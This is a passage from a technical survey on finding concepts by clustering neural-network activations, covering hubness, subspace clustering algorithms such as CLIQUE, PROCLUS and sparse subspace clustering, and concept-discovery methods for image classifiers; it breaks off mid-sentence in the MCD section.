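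High dimension alone doesn't produce hubs. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) shows that hubs disappear when points lie uniformly on a sphere, because no point is then more central than another. Following earlier work, the paper attributes hubs to differences in density, since a point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on its denser side. Collecting more data doesn't remove these differences, and neither does reducing the number of coordinates unless it also discards information, because hubness depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, not the dimension of the space around it.

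Salvy and colleagues wanted reliable distances for judging the output of image generators, so they measured hubness in the embeddings that such evaluations use. They tested four image encoders on four datasets each, and one audio encoder on a music collection. For each point, they counted how many other points had it among their five nearest neighbours. Without hubness, the 1 percent of points with the highest counts would average slightly more than twice the overall mean, and fewer than 1 percent would have a count of zero.

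All 17 combinations exceeded both figures by at least a factor of two. The mildest case among the image encoders was DINOv2 on ImageNet, where the top 1 percent appeared 4.4 times as often as average and 10 percent of the images appeared on no list. For DINOv3, a newer model with 4,096 dimensions instead of 1,024, 20 to 26 percent of the images were antihubs, depending on the dataset. The worst case was VGG16, an older classifier, on photographs of bedrooms, where the top 1 percent appeared 16.6 times as often as average and 31 percent of the images were antihubs.

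Most remedies rescale the distances. One simple method computes each point's average distance to its K nearest neighbours and divides the distance between two points by the geometric mean of their averages. Points in dense regions have small averages, so their distances to others grow and they appear in fewer nearest-neighbour lists. Repeating this step until all the averages are equal gives the iterative contextual dissimilarity measure (ICDM), which an image-retrieval group introduced in 2007.

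| Method | Appearances of the top 1% relative to average | Antihubs |
|---|---|---|
| Original distances | 8.8 | 20% |
| Scaling all vectors to length 1 | 6.0 | 12% |
| One round of rescaling | 3.1 | 3% |
| Repeated rescaling (ICDM) | 1.7 | under 1% |

ICDM did best in all 17 cases that Salvy and colleagues compared. Scaling the vectors to length 1, which makes Euclidean distance rank neighbours as cosine similarity does, helped much less. Real embeddings are still denser in some regions of the sphere than in others. These scores measure only how evenly points appear on the nearest-neighbour lists, so a method could score well while filling the lists with unrelated images. Salvy and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which rescaling methods consistently improved nearest-neighbour classification, which is better evidence that rescaling makes the neighbours more often correct.

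### Hubs in language models

Hubs in a language model can be useful or harmful, depending on what you compare. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, studied five models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B. They took 50,000 passages of 20 words each from three text collections and called a point a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others.

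First they compared passages with possible next tokens, as the model does. They counted a token as near to a passage if the model gave it a high next-token probability. This measure has no distance concentration unless the model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, which a trained model does not do. Yet there were around 500 hubs for each model and collection, and some tokens were on more than 10,000 lists. Nearly all the top hubs were commas, line breaks and words such as "the" and "and".

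These hubs reflect the language, in that tokens that were more frequent in the text tended to appear on the lists more often. The correlation was strongest with frequencies from the collection that the passages came from. For Pythia's predictions on one varied collection, the rank correlation was 0.71 with frequencies from that collection and 0.25 with frequencies from a set of books. Predictions of hub tokens were right 39 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for other tokens. Correcting for hubness here would make the neighbour lists represent the model less accurately.

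Nielsen and colleagues then compared passages with one another, using the Euclidean distance between last-layer activations at the final token. This is closer to what a clustering method does. In the same varied collection, Pythia had 404 hubs, Mistral-7B had 292, Llama-3-8B had 85 and OLMo-7B had 41. Pythia's hubs were less than 1 percent of the passages but filled about 15 percent of the places on the neighbour lists, while OLMo's filled about 1 percent. The hubs appeared as neighbours of passages with largely unrelated content, though Nielsen and colleagues judged this by reading examples rather than measuring it.

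Distances between the output vectors of vocabulary items gave worse results. The hubs were mostly items such as long runs of spaces, control characters and placeholder tokens. In OPT-6.7B, one item was among the ten nearest neighbours of 49,567 others, almost the entire vocabulary. In three of the five models, the distances did not concentrate (some were close to zero) but hubs still appeared, so checking distance contrast cannot rule them out.

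Pythia's training checkpoints are further evidence that hubs depend on more than the number of dimensions. Among passages from the varied collection, there were no hubs after 512 training steps, 77 after 4,000, 324 after 16,000 and 484 after 64,000. The model's width stayed the same throughout, so training must have changed how the activations are distributed.

Hubs most affect clustering methods that start from neighbour lists, such as those using the shared-neighbour similarity that Houle and colleagues tested. A hub on the lists of two unrelated passages makes them look related, and an antihub appears on no other passage's list. K-means does not use neighbour lists, but it has other problems.

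### What full-space clusters correspond to

Clustering activations to find concepts is an old idea in work on image classifiers. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) did this in 2019. Work from 2026 compares clustering with sparse autoencoders. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, wanted to divide a broad concept, such as "contains vegetables", into narrower ones, such as "contains onions" and "contains carrots", without labels for the narrower ones.

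They started with an image model that had learned a set of labelled broad concepts and that computes a separate vector for each. For each broad concept, they separated the images in which the model detected it from the rest, then looked for structure in that concept's vectors within each set. One version used a sparse autoencoder and treated each dictionary entry as a possible narrower concept. The other used TURTLE, a clustering method that takes vectors from several models at once and looks for a division into groups that simple classifiers can separate by a wide margin. With TURTLE, they chose the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.

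Hill and colleagues evaluated the results using labels for narrower concepts, which they had withheld from the first model. They matched the discovered concepts to these labels, trained a second model on the discovered concepts, and scored its predictions on test images by the area under the ROC curve. A control model had the same architecture but no labels for the narrower concepts.

| Dataset | Clustering | Sparse autoencoder | Control |
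|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits to add up | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Simple shapes | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Bird photographs | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Rendered kitchens with ingredients | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Many clusters corresponded to a feature a person had named, such as a specific digit in a specific position. The raw scores make the gain over the control look larger than it is, because the control also captured much of the structure.

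It is hard to tell whether clustering or the autoencoder did better, because their average scores may cover different concepts and only the autoencoder's average leaves out poor matches. For the autoencoder, Hill and colleagues matched each held-out label to the dictionary entry that fitted it best and dropped matches scoring 0.7 or less. For clustering, they matched each cluster to the label that fitted it best and merged the duplicates. They preferred the autoencoder mainly because it needs less computation and no merging.

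Clustering also puts each image in exactly one group. That suits digits, since the top digit can't be both a 6 and a 7, but a kitchen can contain both onions and carrots. Clustering fell slightly behind on the kitchens, although the difference of 0.02 is within the variation between runs.

Clustering was considerably easier in this experiment than it would be on raw activations. Training on labels had led the first model to encode its information about vegetables in one vector, which removed most of the unrelated variation. The good results are evidence that clustering works once someone has found roughly the right subspace, but much weaker evidence that it works on a residual stream, where every concept shares the same vector.

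### One label for each activation

K-means places centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its centre, so it splits the data where that removes the most variance, whether the variance comes from a concept or from something else.

In the earlier example, the means of the two groups are 4 units apart along a single direction. Splitting the data halfway between the means, with a centre in each half, lowers the average squared distance by 4.07. Splitting a normal distribution in half lowers it by 2/π, or 0.64, times the distribution's variance. A direction with no groups therefore gives the better split once its standard deviation exceeds about 2.5. Two-cluster k-means then achieves a lower error by splitting that direction and mixing the two groups, even with unlimited data.

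Increasing the number of clusters helps slowly if one coordinate has a very large spread. If its standard deviation is 30, as in the earlier example, k-means reduces squared error more by slicing that coordinate more finely than by separating the two groups, until there are roughly twenty slices. A researcher might then read through twenty clusters that differ only in that coordinate, with the concept mixed evenly through all of them.

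Standardising removes this problem, but distances then often depend mostly on which word each activation belongs to. Timkey and van Schijndel compared occurrences of the same word in different contexts with pairs of random tokens. In the unprocessed late layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the two kinds of pair were about equally similar. After they removed five dimensions, occurrences of the same word were clearly more similar than random pairs in every layer of all four models. Full-space clustering would probably group such activations by word, making it harder to find a concept that cuts across words, such as whether a sentence is a question.

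If 20 concepts can each be present or absent independently, a method that gives each activation one label needs 2²⁰ clusters, just over a million, to keep every combination apart. With fewer clusters, it has to merge combinations, and k-means tends to merge those that differ only in the concepts that contribute least variance. Twenty separate two-way groupings, each in its own subspace, would describe the same data.

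One partial remedy is to hold the dominant source of variance fixed, for example by clustering only the activations of a single word. Hill and colleagues similarly looked for narrower concepts only among images that shared a broad one. This requires knowing the dominant source, and the clustering has to be repeated for every word.

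## Searching for clusters in subsets of the original coordinates

Axis-parallel and projected clustering algorithms search for each cluster's relevant coordinates separately, so the dominant source of variance doesn't have to be identified beforehand. They cannot try every subset, because the number of subsets of 4,096 coordinates has more than 1,200 digits. Bottom-up algorithms start with single coordinates and combine those that look promising. Top-down algorithms start with rough clusters in the full space and then select the relevant coordinates for each. *SCAF* (Jahirabadkar and Kulkarni, 2013) also classifies the algorithms by whether they allow rotated subspaces, whether a point can belong to several clusters, and whether they measure density on a grid.

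### CLIQUE

*Automatic Subspace Clustering of High Dimensional Data for Data Mining Applications* (Agrawal, Gehrke and colleagues, 1998) introduced the bottom-up algorithm CLIQUE. It divides every coordinate into ξ intervals of equal length, where the user chooses ξ, so any set of coordinates forms a grid of cells. A cell is dense if it contains more than a fraction τ of all the points, where τ is also chosen by the user. A cluster is a set of dense cells in one subspace that connect through shared faces.

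If a cell in k coordinates is dense, its projection onto any k − 1 of them is dense too, because the projection contains all the cell's points and perhaps more. CLIQUE therefore begins by counting the points in each interval of each coordinate and keeping the dense intervals. It combines these into two-dimensional cells, counts again, and keeps the dense cells. To form a three-dimensional candidate, it joins two dense cells that share an interval in one coordinate, and it discards the candidate if any two-dimensional projection is not dense. It repeats these steps in higher dimensions until no candidates are left.

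Suppose there are ten intervals and τ is 15 percent. A coordinate with evenly spread values has about 10 percent of the points in each interval, so none is dense, and CLIQUE can leave that coordinate out of the rest of the search.

CLIQUE outputs a list of clusters, each with its coordinates and a description such as "age from 30 to 50 and salary from 4 to 8". A point can be in several clusters or in none. The running time grows in proportion to the number of points, but exponentially with the largest number of coordinates in any cluster, because every subset of a cluster's coordinates also contains dense cells. A cluster in five coordinates has 31 such subsets, and a cluster in 30 has more than a billion. CLIQUE can save time by dropping subspaces whose dense cells cover few points, at the risk of losing a cluster.

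Agrawal and colleagues tested CLIQUE on synthetic data with up to 100 coordinates, where most clusters were defined by five coordinates. It recovered every cluster, and its running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of coordinates. They also tested DBSCAN, a density-based method that uses distances in the full space. DBSCAN could find five-dimensional clusters in data with seven coordinates, but it found only one of the five clusters with eight coordinates and none with ten.

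### SUBCLU

CLIQUE can miss a cluster that its grid cuts into pieces. If four cells meet in the middle of a cluster, each may contain too few points to be dense. *Density-Connected Subspace Clustering for High-Dimensional Data* (Kailing, Kriegel and Kröger) avoids the grid by applying DBSCAN within subspaces. Its algorithm, SUBCLU, takes a radius ε and a minimum number of points m. A core point has at least m points within distance ε, counting itself. A cluster consists of core points that form a chain with steps of at most ε, plus any other points within ε of them.

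Dropping a coordinate never increases the distance between two points, so core points remain core points, and points in the same cluster stay together. The cluster may gain members, since other points may now come within ε of its core points.

SUBCLU first runs DBSCAN on each coordinate and keeps the coordinates that contain a cluster. At each later stage, it joins two k-dimensional subspaces that share k − 1 coordinates into a (k + 1)-dimensional candidate. It drops the candidate if any of its k-dimensional subspaces has no cluster. Otherwise it picks the k-dimensional subspace with the fewest clustered points and runs DBSCAN only on the clusters there, since no other points can belong to a cluster in the larger subspace.

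SUBCLU finds the same clusters that DBSCAN would find if run on every subspace. Kailing and colleagues found that its running time grew at least quadratically with the number of points, the number of coordinates and the dimension of the clusters. On six synthetic datasets with 10 or 15 coordinates, SUBCLU found 15 of 17 hidden clusters and CLIQUE found 7. They had to write their own version of CLIQUE for this comparison, but they reported its best results over many settings.

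One radius also has to work for every subspace. Distances grow as coordinates are added, so a radius that suits two coordinates may be far too small for ten.

### PROCLUS and ORCLUS

PROCLUS, a projected clustering method from 1999, was the first top-down algorithm. The user chooses the number of clusters, k, and the average number of coordinates per cluster, l. Parsons and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

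1. Take a sample of the data and select candidate medoids that are far apart. A medoid is a data point that serves as the centre of a cluster.
2. Pick k of the candidates at random.
3. For each medoid, compute the average distance to the points around it along each coordinate. Choose the coordinates where this average is unusually small, k × l in total over all the medoids.
4. Assign every point to the nearest medoid. The distance to a medoid is the average absolute difference over that medoid's own coordinates, so medoids with more coordinates are not at a disadvantage.
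5. Replace the medoid that has the fewest points, and any others with too few, by random candidates. Repeat from step 3 as long as the clustering improves.
6. Choose the coordinates once more, this time from the finished clusters, then reassign the points and remove outliers.

Each round mostly consists of computing distances to k medoids, so the running time grows linearly with the number of coordinates, and PROCLUS can handle 4,096 of them. However, the sample may miss small clusters, the results depend heavily on k and l, and the clusters tend to be round and to have similar numbers of coordinates. Step 3 also depends on which points are "around" a medoid, which PROCLUS decides using full-space distances.

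ORCLUS extends the same idea to rotated directions. If a cluster has covariance matrix Σ, its variance along a unit vector v is vᵀΣv. PROCLUS compares the spread along single coordinates, which uses only the diagonal of Σ. ORCLUS computes the whole matrix and keeps the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which are the directions of least variance. For example, if two coordinates each have variance 1 within a cluster and their correlation is 0.98, the variance along (1, −1)/√2 is only 1 − 0.98 = 0.02, which the coordinate variances alone don't reveal.

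ORCLUS defines a cluster by the directions in which its points vary least, whereas PCA keeps the directions in which points vary most. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, measuring distance in each cluster's own directions, and then recomputes those directions. It also merges clusters that are near each other and have similar directions of least variance. The user sets the final number of clusters and the dimension of their subspaces. With 4,096 coordinates, each covariance matrix has 16.8 million entries, and computing its eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of the number of coordinates. This computation was a serious obstacle in 2000 but is manageable now.

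### How the algorithms compare

*Evaluating Clustering in Subspace Projections of High Dimensional Data* (Müller, Günnemann and colleagues, 2009) compared ten algorithms on 23 datasets, with about 100 parameter settings per algorithm and a limit of 30 minutes per run. The ten included CLIQUE, SUBCLU and PROCLUS but not ORCLUS. The main synthetic tests used data with 5 to 75 coordinates and ten hidden clusters. Scores from 0 to 1 measured how well each found cluster matched a hidden one in both points and coordinates.

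The methods that count points in cells or boxes, apart from CLIQUE, scored 0.6 to 0.8 at every number of coordinates tested. PROCLUS and similar methods generally scored 0.4 to 0.7. SUBCLU and the other density-based methods reached that level only with fewer than 20 coordinates. With more, they ran out of time and scored below 0.3. Müller and colleagues mention that SUBCLU's developers had published running times of up to six days.

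MINECLUS, which looks for boxes of a chosen width that contain many points, was the best method overall. The results on two real datasets are typical. One has 9 measurements of each of 214 glass samples, and the other has 16 measurements of each of 7,494 handwritten digits. The F1 score is high if the clusters a method finds cover most of each true class and little else.

| Algorithm | Glass: best F1 | Glass: clusters found | Digits: best F1 | Digits: clusters found |
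|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIQUE | 0.51 | 175–6,169 | 0.30 | 36–1,890 |
| SUBCLU | 0.50 | 831–1,648 | did not finish | – |
| PROCLUS | 0.60 | 26–29 | 0.78 | 17–37 |
| MINECLUS | 0.76 | 6–64 | 0.87 | 64 |

CLIQUE can return more clusters than there are points because it reports the same group in many subspaces. It still had the highest accuracy of any algorithm on the digits, 0.96. Müller and colleagues measured accuracy by training a decision tree to predict each point's digit from the clusters it belonged to. A classifier can evidently do well with hundreds of overlapping clusters even when the clusters match the digits badly, so high accuracy by this measure is weak evidence that a method has found the right groups.

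These tests provide little evidence about concepts carried by few dimensions, because each hidden cluster in the synthetic data occupied 50 to 80 percent of the coordinates. In a smaller comparison, Parsons and colleagues used datasets closer to that case, each with 100,000 points and five clusters in a handful of coordinates. They tested MAFIA, a version of CLIQUE with a grid that adapts to the data, and FINDIT, a top-down method related to PROCLUS.

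With 20 coordinates in total, FINDIT recovered every cluster and all its coordinates, while MAFIA found all five clusters but missed one coordinate in each of four. With 100 coordinates, MAFIA did about as well, though it split the fifth cluster into three. FINDIT missed one cluster completely and found only one of the four coordinates of another. The comparison is not exact, because the two algorithms ran on different datasets. But the result makes sense, since irrelevant coordinates disturb the full-space distances that a top-down method like FINDIT starts from, while a bottom-up method like MAFIA can discard them one at a time.

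But it can do so only if each relevant coordinate stands out on its own. In the synthetic data that Parsons and colleagues used, and in the tests of CLIQUE, a cluster's values fell within a narrow range on each relevant coordinate and were spread evenly over the full range of the others.

### A concept on 16 of 4,096 coordinates

Suppose again that two equally large groups of activations have means 4 units apart, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction within each group. This time the difference between the means is spread evenly over 16 of the 4,096 coordinates. The means then differ by 4/√16 = 1 in each of those coordinates and are equal in the rest.

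An equal mixture of two such normal distributions has two peaks only if the means are more than 2 standard deviations apart. The means are 1 standard deviation apart in each of the 16 relevant coordinates and √2 apart in any pair of them, so no single coordinate or pair shows two peaks. Two peaks first appear with five relevant coordinates, where the distance is √5, or 2.24. There are 9.6 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose five coordinates out of 4,096, and only 4,368 of them contain only relevant coordinates.

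CLIQUE cannot narrow this down. If the intervals are one standard deviation wide, with a boundary at the mean, the interval just above the mean contains 34 percent of the points in an irrelevant coordinate and 31 percent in a relevant one. With τ at 0.5 percent, as in many of the original tests, every coordinate passes, and the relevant ones look slightly less promising. All 8.4 million pairs, 11.4 billion triples and 11.7 trillion sets of four also pass, since each has a cell with more than 1 percent of the points. Raising τ to 12 percent would end the search after the pairs, but it would also eliminate every pair of relevant coordinates. SUBCLU has the same problem. At any reasonable setting, it finds one cluster in each bell-shaped coordinate, so it cannot rule out any pair.

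PROCLUS avoids searching a huge number of subsets, but it starts with poor neighbourhoods. Even among the 1 percent of activations nearest to a typical medoid, only about 57 percent would come from the medoid's own group. Even a neighbourhood drawn entirely from one group would not reveal the relevant coordinates, because every coordinate has the same spread within a group. The relevant coordinates would look different only after standardising, which reduces their variance within a group to 0.8 and leaves the others at 1. For ORCLUS, whitening would produce a much larger difference by reducing the variance within a group to 0.2 along the concept direction. But ORCLUS also needs initial clusters that each come mostly from one group, and whitening makes full-space distances even less useful for finding them.

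None of these searches uses the correlations between coordinates, which are 0.2 for any two of the 16 and 0 for all other pairs. A single matrix multiplication computes all 8.4 million correlations. PCA would find the concept immediately, since the variance is 5 along its direction and 1 along every perpendicular direction. (A later section covers how many activations this takes.) ENCLUS, a variant of CLIQUE, comes closer to using the correlations. One of its criteria is the sum of the coordinates' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, which is zero for independent coordinates and about 0.03 bits for two of the 16.

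In real activations, other concepts also produce correlations, many of them stronger, so PCA would not pick out this concept as easily. I see the example mainly as an argument against counting points one coordinate at a time, not as a reason to expect PCA to work.

No published study appears to have run CLIQUE, SUBCLU, PROCLUS or ORCLUS on the activations of a language model. Their evaluations used synthetic data, gene measurements and small benchmark datasets, so arguments for or against using them in interpretability rely on calculations like the one above. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* is the closest work, since it looks for small sets of neurons that predict a feature, but it uses labels to guide the search.

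### Which coordinates to search

Agrawal and colleagues kept the original coordinates because each one, such as age or salary, meant something to the user, while a weighted sum of many would be hard to interpret. That reason does not apply to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis apart from a few rogue dimensions.

Whether the search succeeds can depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the example so that the concept direction becomes a coordinate, the means are 4 apart in that coordinate. The two intervals next to each peak then contain 17 percent of the points each, and the two intervals in the middle contain 8 percent each. With τ at 12 percent, CLIQUE reports two separate clusters in this coordinate, finds no dense pairs, and stops. It would also report one meaningless cluster in each of the other 4,095 coordinates. At the original τ of 0.5 percent, it would join the two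 groups into one.

Neurons are better candidates because they do form a privileged basis. But an MLP block usually has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, so there are about sixteen times as many pairs to search. A feature spread thinly over 16 neurons would also be as hard to find as the one above.

A bottom-up search is best suited to the features of a sparse autoencoder, because each coordinate is the strength of one dictionary entry and is zero for most tokens. The search then amounts to counting which entries are active together. CLIQUE already works much like this, since Agrawal and colleagues modelled it on Apriori, an algorithm for finding items that often occur together, such as products in a shopping basket. Two entries that are each active on 1 percent of tokens would both be active on 0.01 percent if they were independent, so finding both active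 on 0.5 percent is fifty times the rate expected by chance. The search should count only active entries, because the cell in which every entry is zero is dense for almost any small set of entries.

This approach can find only groups whose parts the autoencoder has already separated. It also misses entries that represent alternative values of one concept. For example, entries for Monday and Tuesday may belong to the same concept subspace, but counting joint activity will not group them if they are rarely active on the same token.

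## Grouping activations that can be built from one another

Activations for Monday and Tuesday may lie in the same plane even if no token activates both days' dictionary entries. Elhamifar and Vidal's sparse subspace clustering (SSC) can cluster them because it groups points by shared linear subspace rather than by closeness. It does not need rough initial clusters, as PROCLUS and ORCLUS do, or test coordinates one at a time, as CLIQUE does.

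### How the method works

Suppose a data point lies in a plane through the origin along with many others. It can be written as a weighted sum of any two of those others that don't lie on the same line through the origin. Points outside the plane might reproduce it too, but that usually takes more of them. SSC therefore tries to write each point as a weighted sum of only a few other points, and treats those points as likely members of the same subspace.

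Finding the smallest possible number of points is computationally intractable in general. Elhamifar and Vidal instead minimise the sum of the absolute weights, which also tends to leave most weights at zero. If Y is the matrix with the data points as its columns, the problem for the point yᵢ is

minimise ‖cᵢ‖₁ subject to yᵢ = Ycᵢ and cᵢᵢ = 0

where cᵢ holds the weights and ‖cᵢ‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The condition cᵢᵢ = 0 rules out the trivial answer that a point equals one times itself.

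The weights then define a graph where the edge between points i and j has strength |cᵢⱼ| + |cⱼᵢ|. If the weights are right, no edge joins points from different subspaces. Real data usually produces some wrong edges, but most of them are weak, and spectral clustering cuts the graph where the edges are weakest. It computes the matrix I − D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2), where W holds the edge strengths and D is a diagonal matrix of W's row sums. The k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues give each point k new coordinates. The algorithm scales each point's coordinates to length 1 and runs k-means on them. If the graph consists of k separate pieces, all the points in one piece have the same new coordinates after scaling, so k-means can easily tell the pieces apart.

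### Two lines in a plane

In a two-dimensional example, four points lie on the x-axis, at (10, 0), (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (−10, 0), and four lie on a second line, at (6, 8), (3, 4), (−3, −4) and (−6, −8). The angle between the lines is 53 degrees.

K-means with two clusters cannot find the lines. The points on each line average to the origin, so grouping them by line gives a total squared distance of 500, the same as putting all eight points in one cluster. Splitting both lines at the origin, with the points on the right in one cluster and those on the left in the other, gives centres at (6, 3) and (−6, −3) and a total of 140.

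SSC writes (5, 0) as half of (10, 0) or minus half of (−10, 0), because either choice gives the smallest possible sum of absolute coefficients, 0.5. Including points from the second line would only increase this sum, since their contributions would have to cancel to keep the result on the x-axis. SSC writes (10, 0) as minus (−10, 0), with a sum of 1. The same happens on the second line, so the graph has exactly two pieces, one for each line.

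Adding a third line through (6, −8) and (−6, 8) makes the problem harder, because points on the second and third lines can now be combined to reproduce points on the first. For example, five sixths of (6, 8) plus five sixths of (6, −8) is (10, 0). The absolute values of these coefficients sum to 1.67, so (−10, 0) is still chosen, since its coefficient of −1 has an absolute value of only 1. But if the second and third lines contained points twice as far out, at (12, 16) and (12, −16), the sum for the wrong answer would be only 0.83, and it would be chosen instead. Elhamifar and Vidal note that one can scale all points to length 1 first, since scaling does not change which subspace a point is in.

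### Noise and subspaces away from the origin

Noisy points do not lie exactly in a subspace, so the full version of the method allows for two kinds of error:

minimise ‖C‖₁ + λₑ‖E‖₁ + (λ_z/2)‖Z‖² subject to Y = YC + E + Z and zeros on the diagonal of C

The matrix C holds the weights, E holds a few large errors, such as a shadow across part of a face, and Z holds small errors in every coordinate. Lowering λₑ or λ_z reduces the penalty on errors, and if either is too low, the solution assigns some points entirely to the error terms and gives them no weights.

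For affine subspaces, Elhamifar and Vidal require the weights used to build each point to add up to 1. Without that requirement, the lines x = −1 and x = 1 are indistinguishable, because the smallest linear subspace containing either line is the whole plane. The linear version therefore depends on where the origin is, so subtracting the mean from a set of activations can change its clusters.

### When the weights stay within one subspace

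Elhamifar and Vidal prove two main results, both for points without noise. The first is about independent subspaces, whose dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they span together. Two different lines in a plane are independent, but three are not. If the points in each subspace span it, the solution builds each point only from others in its own subspace, however small the angles between subspaces are.

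The second result covers subspaces that share only the origin, such as the three lines. If a vector x of length 1 lies in one subspace of dimension d and also in the combined span of the others, then reproducing x from the others must require coefficients with a larger sum of absolute values than reproducing it from that one subspace.

Let θ be the smallest angle between a vector in this subspace and a vector in any other. Suppose a unit-length point x in this subspace is a weighted sum of unit-length points from the other subspaces. Taking the inner product of both sides with x gives 1 on the left and at most cos θ times the sum of the absolute weights on the right, so that sum is at least 1/cos θ.

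For the subspace's own points, choose d of them that span it, and let σ be the smallest singular value of the matrix they form. It is close to 1 if the points are nearly perpendicular and close to 0 if they nearly lie in a smaller subspace. Reproducing x from these points costs at most √d/σ. Success is certain if this is less than 1/cos θ, which gives the condition

σ > √d · cos θ

for the best choice of d points. More varied data and larger angles both make it easier to meet.

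The condition is very strict. Since σ cannot exceed 1 for points of unit length, θ must be more than 60 degrees when d = 4 and more than 84 degrees when d = 100. Yet SSC works well on data with much smaller angles. Elhamifar and Vidal used it to group points tracked through 155 short videos by moving object. Each object gives a subspace of at most 4 dimensions, and the angles between these subspaces are always below 10 degrees. They also grouped photographs of faces by person, with subspaces of about 9 dimensions at angles of 10 to 20 degrees.

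| Method | Error on motion | Error on 2 faces | Error on 10 faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local subspace affinity | 4.9% | 32.8% | 60.4% |
| Spectral curvature clustering | 4.1% | 16.6% | 73.0% |
| Low-rank representation, post-processed | 2.6% | 2.5% | 22.9% |
| SSC | 2.2% | 1.9% | 10.9% |

Local subspace affinity fits a subspace to each point's nearest neighbours. It did badly on faces because many of those neighbours are pictures of other people under the same light. SSC does not use nearest neighbours and mostly avoided this problem. The photographs had 2,016 pixels, so a search for linear subspaces can succeed even in data with many dimensions. However, all the methods received the correct number of groups. The result for independent subspaces can only partly explain SSC's success, because it does not cover noise.

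*A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (Soltanolkotabi and Candès, 2012) proved that SSC can succeed even when subspaces intersect in more than the origin. It measures the overlap of two d-dimensional subspaces by their affinity, the square root of the sum of the squared cosines of their d principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, the second is the smallest among directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The affinity is √d when the subspaces are identical. If the points are spread randomly within each subspace, SSC succeeds as long as the affinity is below this maximum by a logarithmic factor.

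For L subspaces in random orientations in an n-dimensional space, each with about ρ times as many points as dimensions, they prove that it succeeds with high probability if

d < n · c² log ρ / (12 log N)

where N is the total number of points and c is a constant that depends on ρ and equals 1/√8 when ρ is large enough. Take 100 subspaces in a space of 4,096 dimensions, with ten times as many points as dimensions in each. Even with that value of c, the bound allows subspaces of only about 10 dimensions. The bound is cautious, since in simulations SSC coped with dimensions roughly eight to ten times larger than the theory predicts. A bigger doubt for activations is that the analysis leaves out noise. A network's concept subspaces are also unlikely to be in random orientations, since related concepts probably share directions.

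### Cost and faster variants

With N points, SSC solves N problems with N − 1 unknown weights each. Elhamifar and Vidal's solver keeps the full N × N matrix in memory, which takes 40 gigabytes for 100,000 points at four bytes per weight. Shafran and colleagues used 100 million activations, which would need a million times as much memory. Spectral clustering then computes eigenvectors of an N × N matrix.

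Two variants from 2016 make the first step faster. Orthogonal matching pursuit builds up each sum greedily. It takes the point with the largest inner product with the target, subtracts the best fit, takes the point that best matches what is left, refits, and stops after a few points. Elastic net subspace clustering solves

minimise λ‖c‖₁ + ((1 − λ)/2)‖c‖₂² + (γ/2)‖y − Yc‖₂²

for each point y, again without using y itself. The squared penalty spreads the weight over several similar points where the original method might use only one. This gives better-connected graphs, although too much of it brings in points from other subspaces. To save time, the solver works on a small set of candidates and adds points only if they could improve the solution.

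### SSCCD

Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) applied the elastic net variant to image classifiers in *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*. They preferred it to matching pursuit because it tolerates noise and let them remove outliers.

A convolutional layer produces a grid of activations, one for each location in the image. On a 14 × 14 grid, a thousand images supply 196,000 activations. SSCCD takes a random subset of these, usually from images of one class, and proceeds as follows:

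1. Compute the elastic net weights for each activation.
2. Discard activations with an unusually large sum of absolute weights, with the cut at the 75th percentile, and recompute the weights for the rest.
3. Build the graph and divide it by spectral clustering.
4. Run PCA on each cluster and keep the leading components, up to an estimate of the cluster's intrinsic dimension. These components are the basis of the concept subspace.

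The second step comes from Soltanolkotabi and Candès, who show that the sum of absolute weights is on the order of √n for a random outlier in n dimensions, but at most on the order of √d for a point in a d-dimensional subspace.

Once SSCCD has a basis for a concept's subspace, it can process new activations without clustering them. It computes the angle between the activation at each location and the subspace, then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image to make a concept map. The concept is considered present where the angle is within a cutoff, set to the median angle among the activations in the original cluster. To measure relevance, SSCCD uses a standard attribution method to estimate how much the region inside the cutoff contributed to the prediction. The main experiments used Integrated Gradients, and another method, PredDiff, ranked the concepts similarly.

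Vielhaben and colleagues tested SSCCD on two classifiers trained on ImageNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, and on a ResNet50 trained to recognise attributes of celebrity faces. They fixed the number of concepts in advance, at five in most experiments. For basketball photographs in VGG16, four of the five concepts appeared in the test images and looked like shirts, heads, the ball, and the floor or wall of the gym. PCA on the same activations, with one direction per concept, gave less coherent regions and no concept for the ball. PCA did better on golden retrievers, which look more alike, though it used two directions for the nose.

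For police vans, the most relevant concept in both networks included the livery. ResNet50 also had a separate concept for the emergency lights, which was not among the five for VGG16. This could be a difference between the networks, but it could also come from asking for exactly five concepts or from using different layers.

The evidence from faces is weaker. Vielhaben and colleagues found concepts for the chin, nose and hair in pictures of men and regarded them as highly specific. But the smallest angle in each picture, relative to the cutoff, averaged 0.95, 0.99 and 0.98 for men and 0.99, 1.05 and 1.01 for women, a difference of only a few percent.

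One test compared SSCCD with ACE, an earlier method that clusters image segments with k-means. In each image, the region containing the most relevant concept was filled in from its surroundings, then the region containing the next most relevant, and so on. The more accuracy falls for a given share of pixels removed, the better the concepts match what the network relies on. On ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell faster with SSCCD than with ACE. However, the result depends on the quality of both the concepts and the relevance scores, which the two methods compute differently. The network may also behave unpredictably on images with large areas filled in.

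### MCD and its completeness guarantee

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, kept the clustering and the PCA step but replaced the maps and the relevance scores. MCD splits each activation φ into one part for each concept subspace, plus a part perpendicular to all of them:

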